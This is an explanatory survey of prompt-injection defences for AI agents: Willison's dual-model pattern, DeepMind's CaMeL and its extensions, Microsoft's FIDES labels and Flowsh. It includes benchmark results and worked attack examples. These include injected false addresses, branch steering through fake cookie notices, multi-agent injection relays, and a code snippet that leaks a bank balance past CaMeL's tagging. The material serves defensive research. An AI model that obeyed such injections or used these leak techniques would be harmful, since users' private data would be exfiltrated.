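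Python code for analysis and charts is riskier than SQL, because it can do far more than query a database. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite CVE-2024-5565, a published flaw, as an example of an attacker running code this way. They recommend a sandbox that allows only the necessary connections, and say that this doesn't reduce the agent's usefulness. But a sandbox doesn't stop the results from revealing too much. One of their sample questions is about the distribution of salaries in a department. If only one person works there, a correct chart shows that person's salary to whoever asked.

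## CaMeL: planning without reading the data

A model that writes database queries without seeing the rows can't explain why customers are angry, because that requires reading their messages. An assistant could leave the reading to a second model that can't act on what it reads. Willison (2023) proposed this division in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In 2025 Google DeepMind developed the idea into CaMeL, which also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

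### Two models and a controller

In Willison's design, a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and the design assumes an attacker may take control of this model at any time. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

The controller stores each result under a name, and the privileged model receives only the name. If Anna asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store its text as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and reports only that it is ready. The privileged model then has the controller show `$VAR2` to Anna. Hidden instructions in the email can corrupt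 the summary, but they never reach a model that can send anything.

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can pass on its answer after checking that it is one of them, because a word from a known list can't contain an instruction.

Willison also called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. The quarantined model also still writes the summary that Anna reads. That summary could contain a scrambled string that encodes her emails, with the promise of a funny picture if she pastes it into a website. Willison's rules also forbid links and images that point to unapproved addresses, to block attacks like the one on Anna's mailbox.

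### The false address

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL, identifies a further gap. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with the paper's example, in which a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

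The privileged model can plan this task correctly without reading the notes. The plan is to find the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. An attacker can redirect the document without changing any of these steps. Suppose the notes are in an email thread, and the attacker has replied with hidden text telling any model that reads the thread to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model returns that address, and the controller stores it in a variable. The privileged model sees only the variable's name, so it has the document sent to the attacker.

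Willison's pattern protects the control flow (the choice and order of actions) but not the data flow (the values that pass from one action to the next).

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", keeps the two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter, a program that runs code one instruction at a time. The privileged model acts as a planner and writes the whole plan at the start, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. If Anna makes the request about Bob, a simplified plan might be:

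```python
notes = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
title = ask_reader("Find the document Bob asked for", notes, Text)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The planner writes these lines from Anna's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the notes, so the attacker's reply can't add a line to the plan.

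The interpreter runs the first line and attaches a tag to the result. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tag records the value's sources and permitted readers. Here the source is a thread that includes a stranger's message, and the readers might be the people who attended the meeting. DeepMind calls these tags capabilities. The interpreter uses them to determine what it may do with a value, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense gives its holder the right to do something.

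For the second line, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, the reader, which must return an email address. The reader therefore can't pass on a paragraph of instructions, but the address can still be wrong. The attacker's hidden text causes the reader to return the attacker's address. Because the interpreter derived `address` from `notes`, it marks the address as coming from the same untrusted thread. The attacker can corrupt the title in the same way and make the plan fetch a salary report.

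Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags. The function allows or refuses the call and gives a reason, and no model takes part in the check. An email policy might require that Anna already trusts the recipient or that the recipient already has permission to read the attachment. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter refuses to send the document or asks Anna for approval.

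Without an attack, Bob's real address would have come from the same thread and carried the same tag. CaMeL would send the email if Bob already had access to the document. Otherwise it would ask Anna about Bob, just as it asks about the attacker. CaMeL checks where an address came from but not whether it is correct, so Anna would have to notice a false one herself.

The planner never sees the notes or the document, and no model reads the document in this plan. The reader sees private notes and a stranger's text together, as Copilot's model did in EchoLeak, but it can only return a value for the interpreter to tag. Willison points out that reading is easier than planning, so a small model on Anna's computer could do it. The company that runs the planner would then receive her request but none of her data.

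### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) includes CaMeL's published AgentDojo results for GPT-4o in a comparison. With CaMeL, GPT-4o completed 53.6% of the tasks when nobody attacked and 54.5% under attack, and no attack succeeded. In the paper's own run without a defence, GPT-4o completed 83.0% of the tasks and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. The figures come from separate runs, so the drop of about 29 percentage points in task completion is approximate. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

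*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a lower score for CaMeL from a rerun of its released code, adapted to the paper's test setup. CaMeL again stopped all 629 attacks, giving it the lowest attack success rate in the comparison, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival system in which the model still chooses its next step after each tool call, completed 59.

The policies account for much of the lost usefulness. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with the policies on and off, three times per task. Some of the attacked runs didn't finish, so the totals in the last column differ.

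| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Both models completed 37.5% of the tasks with the policies on. The margin of error that Garby and colleagues report for this figure is only possible if six of the 16 tasks succeeded every time and the other ten never did. A better planner would probably not have helped much with those ten, because the policies seem to have made them impossible.

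Even with the policies off, very few attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues note that in 97 of the 144 pairs of tasks and attacks, the attacker needs an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain. An injection can't make CaMeL transfer money if the user asked only for a summary of recent spending. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already includes the kind of action the attacker needs, so the attacker only has to corrupt a value. AgentDojo's standard injections are a weak test of this second kind of attack because they mostly contain instructions to do something new. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would try to manipulate the reader's answers, as in the example with Bob.

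### When a document determines the steps

CaMeL can pay a bill described in a file if its policies permit the payment. The planner can plan for one payment without seeing the file, and the reader can supply the amount and the account number. A request to do whatever Bob asks in his latest email is much harder to carry out. Bob might want to move a meeting, receive a file or cancel an order, and the planner has to write the steps before the email is read. An ordinary agent would read the email and then choose a tool.

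One of AgentDojo's banking tasks tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's planner sometimes solved this by writing a plan with a branch for every tool and letting the file's contents determine which branches ran. The planner had still written all the code, as CaMeL requires, but with the policies off, an attacker who wrote the file had nearly as much control as over an ordinary agent.

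Plans can also fail because they are written before any tool has returned a result. The planner has to write code that picks a date or a price out of a result it hasn't seen. When Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended CaMeL to groups of agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, they therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool, as CaMeL's original developers had done. Sometimes a result shows that the task needs another step, which a fixed plan can't add. In tests on industrial equipment, some agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the plan sometimes continued without detecting the substitution.

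A strict policy can block a task even when the planner knows every step. For example, a rule that payments may go only to trusted accounts will block payment of a bill that arrives in a file a stranger could have written. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent answers an email using the user's private notes. An injection in the email could make the reader copy the notes into the reply. Tags prevent this leak because the interpreter treats any reply based on the notes as private and refuses to send it. But the interpreter also refuses when there was no attack, even if the reply is only "Yes, Tuesday suits me", as long as the reader consulted the notes to write it.

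Garby and colleagues also discuss two injections that counted as successes in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment described in a file that the attacker had written. The CaMeL researchers don't count this among the attacks their design is meant to stop, since the user had asked the agent to rely on the file. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews to the user, and AgentDojo's scoring software wrongly counted the quoted text as a successful attack.

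### Who writes the policies

The CaMeL paper concludes that prompt injections are not solved. Willison quotes and shares the researchers' concern that users have to write and maintain security policies. He adds that after two decades of work on application security, he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for cloud permissions. He nevertheless welcomed CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and liked that it relied on established security engineering instead of another model trained to spot attacks.

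Writing policies takes more work as the number of tools grows. In *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), Tallam and Miller of the security company SentinelAI expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They propose sorting actions by risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data was involved, and sending email or money would need the full check and stronger approval. They haven't tested how many of the tasks that fail because of CaMeL would succeed under this scheme.

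CaMeL can prompt the user for approval instead of refusing an action. This allows some tasks to be completed that would otherwise fail, but its developers acknowledge that it brings back approval fatigue. Each prompt could give a specific reason, for example that Bob's address came from a thread a stranger had written in. That might help users decide, but if most such addresses are genuine, users will get used to approving the requests.

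### Leaks through the plan's behaviour

The behaviour of a CaMeL plan can reveal private data, just as the order in which Claude opened web pages could. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel. Tallam and Miller describe a plan that opens a web page once for each unit of a secret number. None of the requests contains the number, but the page's owner can learn it by counting them. If a plan stops with an error only when a private value meets some condition, the owner can learn one bit when the next request doesn't arrive. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting the length of loops that depend on private data, or combining the requests into one.

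Some leaks come from the way CaMeL's interpreter assigns tags. If a plan sends an email only when a bank balance exceeds 10,000, the interpreter recognises that the email depends on private data and blocks it. Garby and colleagues get round this by adapting a classic example from research on data tracking:

```python
rich = True
low = True
if balance > 10000:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
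if rich:
    send_email(to=outsider, body="Hello")
```

When the balance is above 10,000, the interpreter sets `low` to false and tags it as private. It then skips the line that would make `rich` false, so it never tags `rich` as private. The last test appears to depend only on public data, so the interpreter sends the email. When the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and the interpreter sends nothing. The outsider can tell whether the balance is above 10,000 by seeing if the email arrives.

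CaMeL's retries create another leak. When a plan fails, ordinary software outside the interpreter lets the planner try again, and the new attempt starts without the old tags. Whether a policy blocked the previous attempt can depend on private data, so a retry can reveal one bit of it. Twenty such bits can distinguish about a million values, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole bank balance. The CaMeL researchers knew about this and censored the error messages the planner receives, but Garby and colleagues note that censoring gives no formal guarantee.

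An injection in an email can't easily exploit either flaw, because it can't write the plan. The danger is greater if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, or if an honest request produces a revealing plan. For example, Anna might ask the assistant to confirm an order only if the company's account can cover it. The supplier then learns something about the account from whether a confirmation arrives. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that tags that track data but ignore branches like this one can't protect every plan.

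Garby and colleagues also found a mistake in the tagging. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer text made the value count as trusted. A plan might do this during ordinary work, such as when it builds a message around a name from a web page, so this flaw may matter more in practice than the elaborate example with the bank balance.

### Agents that give orders to other agents

Many newer systems have one agent that divides up the work and others that specialise in databases, email or the web. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

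In their test, a user asked to have a summary of job applicants' details sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to email the same details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the database's contents as untrusted, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinating agent included the summary, with the injection, in its instructions to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the instructions as a request from its user, so its planner read the injection and added a step that emailed the details to the outside address.

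The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, has agents pass instructions and named values through separate channels. The receiving agent's planner can't read the values, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This extends Willison's named variables from one agent to several.

To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

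| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the policies were off, so the improvement came from keeping untrusted text away from the planners. The models, tools and attacks stayed the same, so for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro this is the clearest evidence so far of what that separation achieves by itself. Like other AgentDojo results, it doesn't directly measure leaks. CaMeL also makes the planner commit to a plan at the start, so restricting what the planner can read isn't the only change.

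GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the test can't show whether CaMeL makes it any safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because contestants in the public competition described earlier could adapt their attacks and succeeded against every model they faced. For the newest models, CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on how cleverly the attacker words the injection.

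Stronger models seem to lose less usefulness under CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. These figures don't include the loss from policies, which was large in the banking tests.

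### Agents that operate a computer

An agent that operates a computer looks at the screen, clicks or types, and looks again. CaMeL's planner can't see the screen, so Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had it prepare for what might appear. The plan has a quarantined model describe the screen, checks whether the description matches an expected condition, such as an open login page, and follows the branch written for that case.

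The average plan for operating a computer had 213 lines of code, 41 tool calls and nearly 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about five tool calls for an AgentDojo task. In any one run, about half of the plan goes unused because it covers situations that don't arise. Even so, the agent used only 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one.

The researchers tested the agent on OSWorld, a set of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, and report that it keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The published counts imply that this figure covers the 109 automatically scored tasks that an undefended agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed. The CaMeL version completed 62 of them, or 57%, at least once in five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, with a single attempt. Foerster and colleagues call the five-attempt score an upper bound because it assumes that something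 can pick out the successful plan. A user can't always run five plans and keep the best, because a failed one may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

They also report that UI-TARS, a small open model, improves by up to 19% when a stronger model writes its plans. Of the 339 tasks that software could score, the undefended model completed 60. With CaMeL, it completed 51 with one attempt and 77 with three, so the improvement also depends on the extra attempts.

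An attacker can still influence which branch the plan takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most plans for web tasks include a step that closes cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the quarantined model gave the fake notice's position as the place to click. The agent then clicked through to a site the attacker chose, while still following its plan. If the agent then fills in a form there, it could hand over private data.

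CaMeL's policies help little here, because a policy can recognise a command that sends email but cannot determine what a click at a particular point on the screen will do. The researchers instead compared the screen with the page's underlying code and asked a second model to check each click. One version of the fake notice got past the code comparison. The second model struggled to catch fake notices without also blocking legitimate clicks, and small changes to an advertisement's pixels also fooled it.

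A similar problem may explain a poor result for agents that work through shell commands. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's controls to such agents and tested five models, each on 200 combinations of attacks and tasks. It found no statistically significant reduction in successful attacks. This doesn't show that every version of CaMeL would fail, but a shell command can do almost anything, so a rule based on the type of action does little to separate harmful commands from harmless ones.

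### Checking the plan first, or letting the model look again

Because CaMeL's plan is a program, other software can examine it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to do this. Their examples include a security team that must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would discover a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of every state it could pass through and checks the map against rules such as:

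AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted)

"AG" means "in every state on every possible path", so the rule forbids any plan that could send a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planner the sequence of steps that leads to the violation, and the planner can repair the plan before any tool runs. Because the map simplifies loops, CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, can only be checked when the plan runs.

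Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that recovers more of the lost tasks. Its planner first practises on invented data, where it can make mistakes and read error messages without learning anything private. It can also write exceptions into the plan in advance, for example to trust an account number from a particular file. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in the task where the user tells the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies. Without the exceptions, Randori blocked that attack too, but its completion rate was 10 to 13 percentage points lower with the two models tested.

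*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relies on a programming language whose compiler rejects code that breaks the security rules, so keeping the planner from seeing results matters less. Garby and colleagues note that such systems let the model read untrusted data and then write more code. Under direct attack, with the rules enforced, the system completed more tasks than CaMeL with all four models tested. The 95% confidence intervals for its lead ranged from about 8 to 35 percentage points. But once the model has read an injection, safety depends entirely on the language's rules.

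Google has used part of the idea in Chrome, where Gemini can carry out tasks on websites. Google says the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks the agent's proposed actions. Google Cloud describes the critic as isolated. The main planning model still reads the web pages, so it can change its plan when a page contains something unexpected, which CaMeL's planner can't do. Google acknowledges that reading the pages also leaves the model open to prompt injection, so an attacker's page can try to change the plan.

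## FIDES: labelling data and restricting where it may go

CaMeL's planner must write every step before it reads anything, so it struggles with requests such as "do whatever Bob asks in his latest email". FIDES, a system from Microsoft researchers, lets the model choose its next step after each tool call, as an ordinary agent does. Software records the source of everything the model has read and who may see it, and checks each tool call against that record. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe the design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

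### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control is a security method from the 1970s. Software labels each piece of data, and anything a program computes from that data gets a label derived from the labels of its inputs. The method restricts where a file's contents may go even after the file is open, whereas an ordinary access check, such as GitHub's check of a token, decides only whether someone may open it.

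FIDES gives data two labels. The integrity label is "untrusted" if an attacker could have influenced the data, and "trusted" otherwise. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. Both ideas are much older than language models. According to *SPA* (2026), the confidentiality rule follows the Bell–LaPadula model, which keeps sensitive data from destinations not permitted to receive it. The integrity rule follows Biba's model, which keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

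When a result draws on two inputs, the labels combine as follows, where i is the integrity label and R the set of permitted readers:

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (untrusted if i₁ or i₂ is untrusted, otherwise trusted; R₁ ∩ R₂)

The result of combining two inputs is untrusted if either input is. Only people allowed to read both inputs may read the result, because it could reveal something about either one.

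Software can often trace which inputs affected the result of ordinary code, but it can't do this reliably inside a language model. FIDES therefore gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything in its context. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that FIDES does not establish whether a particular input influenced the output. FIDES treats every input as if it had, which errs on the side of safety but blocks some harmless actions.

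### An outside email and a salary file

Suppose Anna's assistant opens a salary file that only Anna and her manager, Clara, may read. Its label is (trusted, {Anna, Clara}). The assistant then reads an email that a stranger sent to Anna, with the label (untrusted, {Anna, stranger}). The context now has the label

(untrusted, {Anna, Clara} ∩ {Anna, stranger}) = (untrusted, {Anna})

The policy in FIDES's tests allows a call to a tool that sends information, such as email, if either the context is trusted or every recipient is allowed to read the content. It allows a call to a tool that does something consequential, such as paying money, only if the context is trusted.

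| Tool call | After the salary file only | After the salary file and the email |
|---|---|---|
| Open another file | Allowed | Allowed |
| Email a summary to Anna | Allowed | Allowed, if it contains no untrusted link |
| Email a summary to Clara | Allowed | Blocked |
| Email a summary to the stranger | Allowed | Blocked |
| Make a payment | Allowed | Blocked |

The policy stops the theft even if the model follows every instruction in the stranger's email. It also blocks a message to Clara, who may read the salaries but did not receive the email.

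In the middle column, the assistant can send salaries to a stranger. FIDES allows this because only Anna and trusted sources have influenced the context, so it treats the disclosure as her decision. This protects her from attackers but not from a model that misunderstands her. A stricter policy can require both conditions, and FIDES applies such a policy when the agent adds people to a calendar event.

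### How one email restricts everything after it

An assistant that reads email will encounter untrusted text almost immediately, and from then on it can do very little. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in the company's version of FIDES, where once an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that item. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the general problem, "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

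Costa and colleagues added labels and policies to an ordinary agent running GPT-4o and tested it on AgentDojo. The share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and the share of Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%. Travel tasks were unaffected, because many of them need only tools that the policy permits in an untrusted context.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a similar loss in an outside test. It applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, apparently without FIDES's remedy for the problem, and added a defence that repeats the user's request. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks, compared with 83.7% with the repeated request alone, and the attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.6%.

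The same paper tested a policy that judges each action separately. Under this policy, an agent that has read a stranger's email may still act if the user asked for that action and its destination came from an acceptable source. Agents completed 62.5% of tasks, and 0.9% of attacks succeeded, which suggests that much of what the blanket rule blocked was harmless. But someone has to write rules for the individual actions and their details, which also worried CaMeL's developers.

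### Hidden variables and yes-or-no answers

FIDES keeps the labels and tries to stop untrusted text from entering the context. When a tool returns a result, software compares each part's label with the context's label. If adding a part would make the context's label stricter, the software stores that part in a hidden variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, as in Willison's dual-model design. For a list of emails, the planner might see who sent each message but not its text.

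The planner can pass a hidden variable to a tool without reading its contents. If Anna asks it to forward her three latest emails to Clara, the planner puts the variable's name where the message text should go. The message text is untrusted, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are trusted. FIDES labels the call and each of its arguments separately, so a policy can distinguish between them.

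When the planner needs to know what the text says, it can open the variable, which copies the text and its label into the context and restricts what the planner can do next. Or it can ask a separate reader that has no tools. The reader's answer goes into another hidden variable, but the planner can specify the answer's format, for example yes or no. As the reader writes, software enforces the format by excluding every token that would break it.

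Suppose Anna asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to her calendar. CaMeL would need a plan with a branch prepared in advance. FIDES's planner has the reader check whether the emails contain a request, then opens the one-word answer. If it is "yes", the planner has the reader extract the meeting details into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool.

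A one-word answer, like the fixed categories Willison allowed, cannot contain a new instruction. FIDES includes the answer's format in its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source where it would reject free text.

A single bit still gives an attacker some influence. The stranger can trick the reader into answering "yes", which puts an unwanted meeting in Anna's calendar. If the question is whether a hotel's reviews are good enough to book it, a fake review can cause a booking. The attacker can only bring about outcomes that the planner was already choosing between.

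Leaked bits also add up, as they did when Claude spelled out a name by opening links. FIDES's labels don't count the answers, since combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. Limiting the total leaked therefore requires a separate counter.

### What hiding the text achieves by itself

Costa and colleagues also ran their agents with the policies switched off, which shows the effect of hiding untrusted text without restricting where data may go. All three agents used GPT-4o and faced the same attacks. The last column gives the average across AgentDojo's four settings without attacks.

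| What the planner can read | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 152 | 84.3% |
| Trusted text, and hidden text when it chooses to look or asks the reader | 21 | 60.6% |
| Trusted text only, with no reader | 0 | 46.5% |

Hiding the text stopped 86% of the successful attacks, and removing the planner's ability to inspect the hidden text stopped the rest. Each step also reduced usefulness. The 46.5% includes some lucky guesses at answers the planner had no way of knowing. In one banking task, the planner had to find the price of a New Year's gift and picked the only payment dated 1 January.

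This comparison comes closer than most to testing the effect of keeping a model away from private data, but it measures the effect of keeping the planner away from untrusted text. In these tests, FIDES hid data from the planner only if its integrity label marked it as untrusted. A trusted salary file would have gone straight into the planner's context, protected only by the policy on who may receive it.

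### Results with the policies on

Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against FIDES with its policies on. AgentDojo's scoring software recorded three, which they discounted after inspecting them. Across all the agents, the cases they discounted included tool calls that the policy had blocked and injections that only changed the wording of an answer. One such injection told the assistant to recommend a particular destination to a traveller. FIDES doesn't try to prevent that kind of manipulation, though a traveller who followed the recommendation might consider the attack successful.

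Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much they depend on data, to explain the effect on usefulness. In some tasks, the planner can choose every step without seeing any results. Others need a reader to summarise or extract something, but the steps stay the same. In data-dependent tasks, the right steps depend on what the data says. The table shows the share of tasks in each setting that are data-dependent and the share of all tasks that the agents completed. OpenAI's o1 dates from the same period as GPT-4o and reasons at length before it answers.

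| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | GPT-4o, unprotected | GPT-4o, FIDES | o1, unprotected | o1, FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 5.0% | 75.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 41.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 52.5% | 96.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 47.6% | 87.6% | 54.3% |

With FIDES, GPT-4o completed about 52% of tasks when each setting is weighted by its number of tasks. This is close to CaMeL's published 53.6%, though the two systems enforce different policies.

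Costa and colleagues expect a perfect model to complete all the tasks that aren't data-dependent, which make up 56.2% of banking tasks and 57.1% of Slack tasks. With o1, FIDES already reached the banking figure and nearly reached the Slack figure, so a better model would gain little in either setting unless the policies changed. Many of the lost banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but FIDES blocks payments once the agent has read the file. The model made a large difference in travel, where GPT-4o often confused variable names or forgot to use the reader. o1 made these mistakes less often.

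Costa and colleagues left the enforced answer formats out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them. The argument that a one-bit answer is safer than free text is sound, but these results don't measure how well the formats work.

### What the guarantee covers

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that tool calls don't copy anything secret to a place an attacker can see. Let g be the effect of any sequence of tool calls on stored data, and suppose d₁ and d₂ are two versions of that data that differ only in secrets, so the attacker can't tell them apart. Then the attacker can't tell g(d₁) from g(d₂) either.

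The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what the choice of sequence reveals. As with CaMeL, a supplier could learn something about a company's account from whether a confirmation arrives. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network traffic. A stronger property, non-interference, would cover the choice of steps, but Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid the agent to write anything public after reading anything secret. Garby and colleagues object that FIDES's guarantee is weakest where an attacker can turn data into choices, because leaks of that kind can be efficient.

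FIDES also treats its final answer to the user as harmless by default. EchoLeak sent data out through such an answer by putting it in the address of an image. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating any displayed link to a server outside an allowlist as a public channel, so the policy would cover it.

Above all, the guarantee assumes correct labels. For the tests, Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but the labels then matched the attacks perfectly. A company has to decide which data is untrusted before any attack occurs. Confidentiality labels are also difficult to get right. FIDES infers an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but they may have shared it with others.

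### Asking the user less often

An agent can ask the user about a blocked action instead of giving up. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this makes the usual comparison unfair to systems like FIDES. To be safe, an unprotected agent needs a person to approve each consequential action, so the researchers compared how many tasks each agent could finish with few or no approvals.

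PRUDENTIA is a version of FIDES whose planner is given the policies and the label of its own context. The planner must give a justification before opening a hidden variable. The table gives the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for each consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
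| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. It also cost more to run, at about 3.9 cents for a banking task with GPT-4o, compared with about 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for labels alone, though Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs.

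PRUDENTIA needs fewer approvals partly because it lets the user endorse a whole piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can mark the email as trustworthy once instead of approving ten actions. But if an attacker wrote one of the tasks, the user has only one chance to notice it. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user always decides correctly, which Anthropic's study of human reviewers gives little reason to expect.

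### Labels in Microsoft's products

In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker submits a report with instructions for the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The agent may read the file, but FIDES then marks the agent's context as private. The comment tool accepts only public content, so FIDES blocks the comment or asks the user whether to post it.

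This protection depends on the developer having labelled the file-reading tool. The framework treats the results of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so without that label the passwords would have passed the confidentiality check. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to the MCP server that Invariant Labs had attacked. Once an agent has read both a public issue and a private repository, its context is untrusted and private, and the policy stops it from posting publicly. It can still work freely with only public repositories or only private ones. The server supplies the labels, but a separate service enforces them, according to the documentation of the label code, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026). The labels therefore give no protection if the user's application ignores them. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot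 CLI, has an experimental setting that enforces them, but only for selected tools on that server.

The server marks everything in a private repository as trusted, but strangers' text can get into private systems, as it did when a customer's email automatically became an internal Jira ticket. If a company copies such emails into a private repository, the server will give any attacker's instructions in them the same label as the company's own code.

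Labels can also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an assistant to answer some unread emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. After the assistant has read both, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without asking.

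### Labels for shell commands

FIDES checks a tool call before it runs, which works for sending an email but not for a shell command, whose effects are hard to predict. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), also from Microsoft, checks what the command does while it runs. It runs each command in a sandbox and records every file the command opens. All network traffic goes through a program that compares the label of everything read so far with the destination, and holds back any request that breaks the policy. Changes to files stay in a temporary layer until the command has finished and the system has checked them. It stores labels with the files, so they still apply in a later session.

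The researchers tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, running each three times, and on 19 attacks. They assumed that once an injection reached the model, the attacker could dictate everything the model wrote. The results therefore don't depend on how well the model resists injections, unlike the Claude Code result, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. With nobody available to approve actions, none of 40 attack runs succeeded against Flowsh, while all 51 succeeded in a sandbox that allowed everything.

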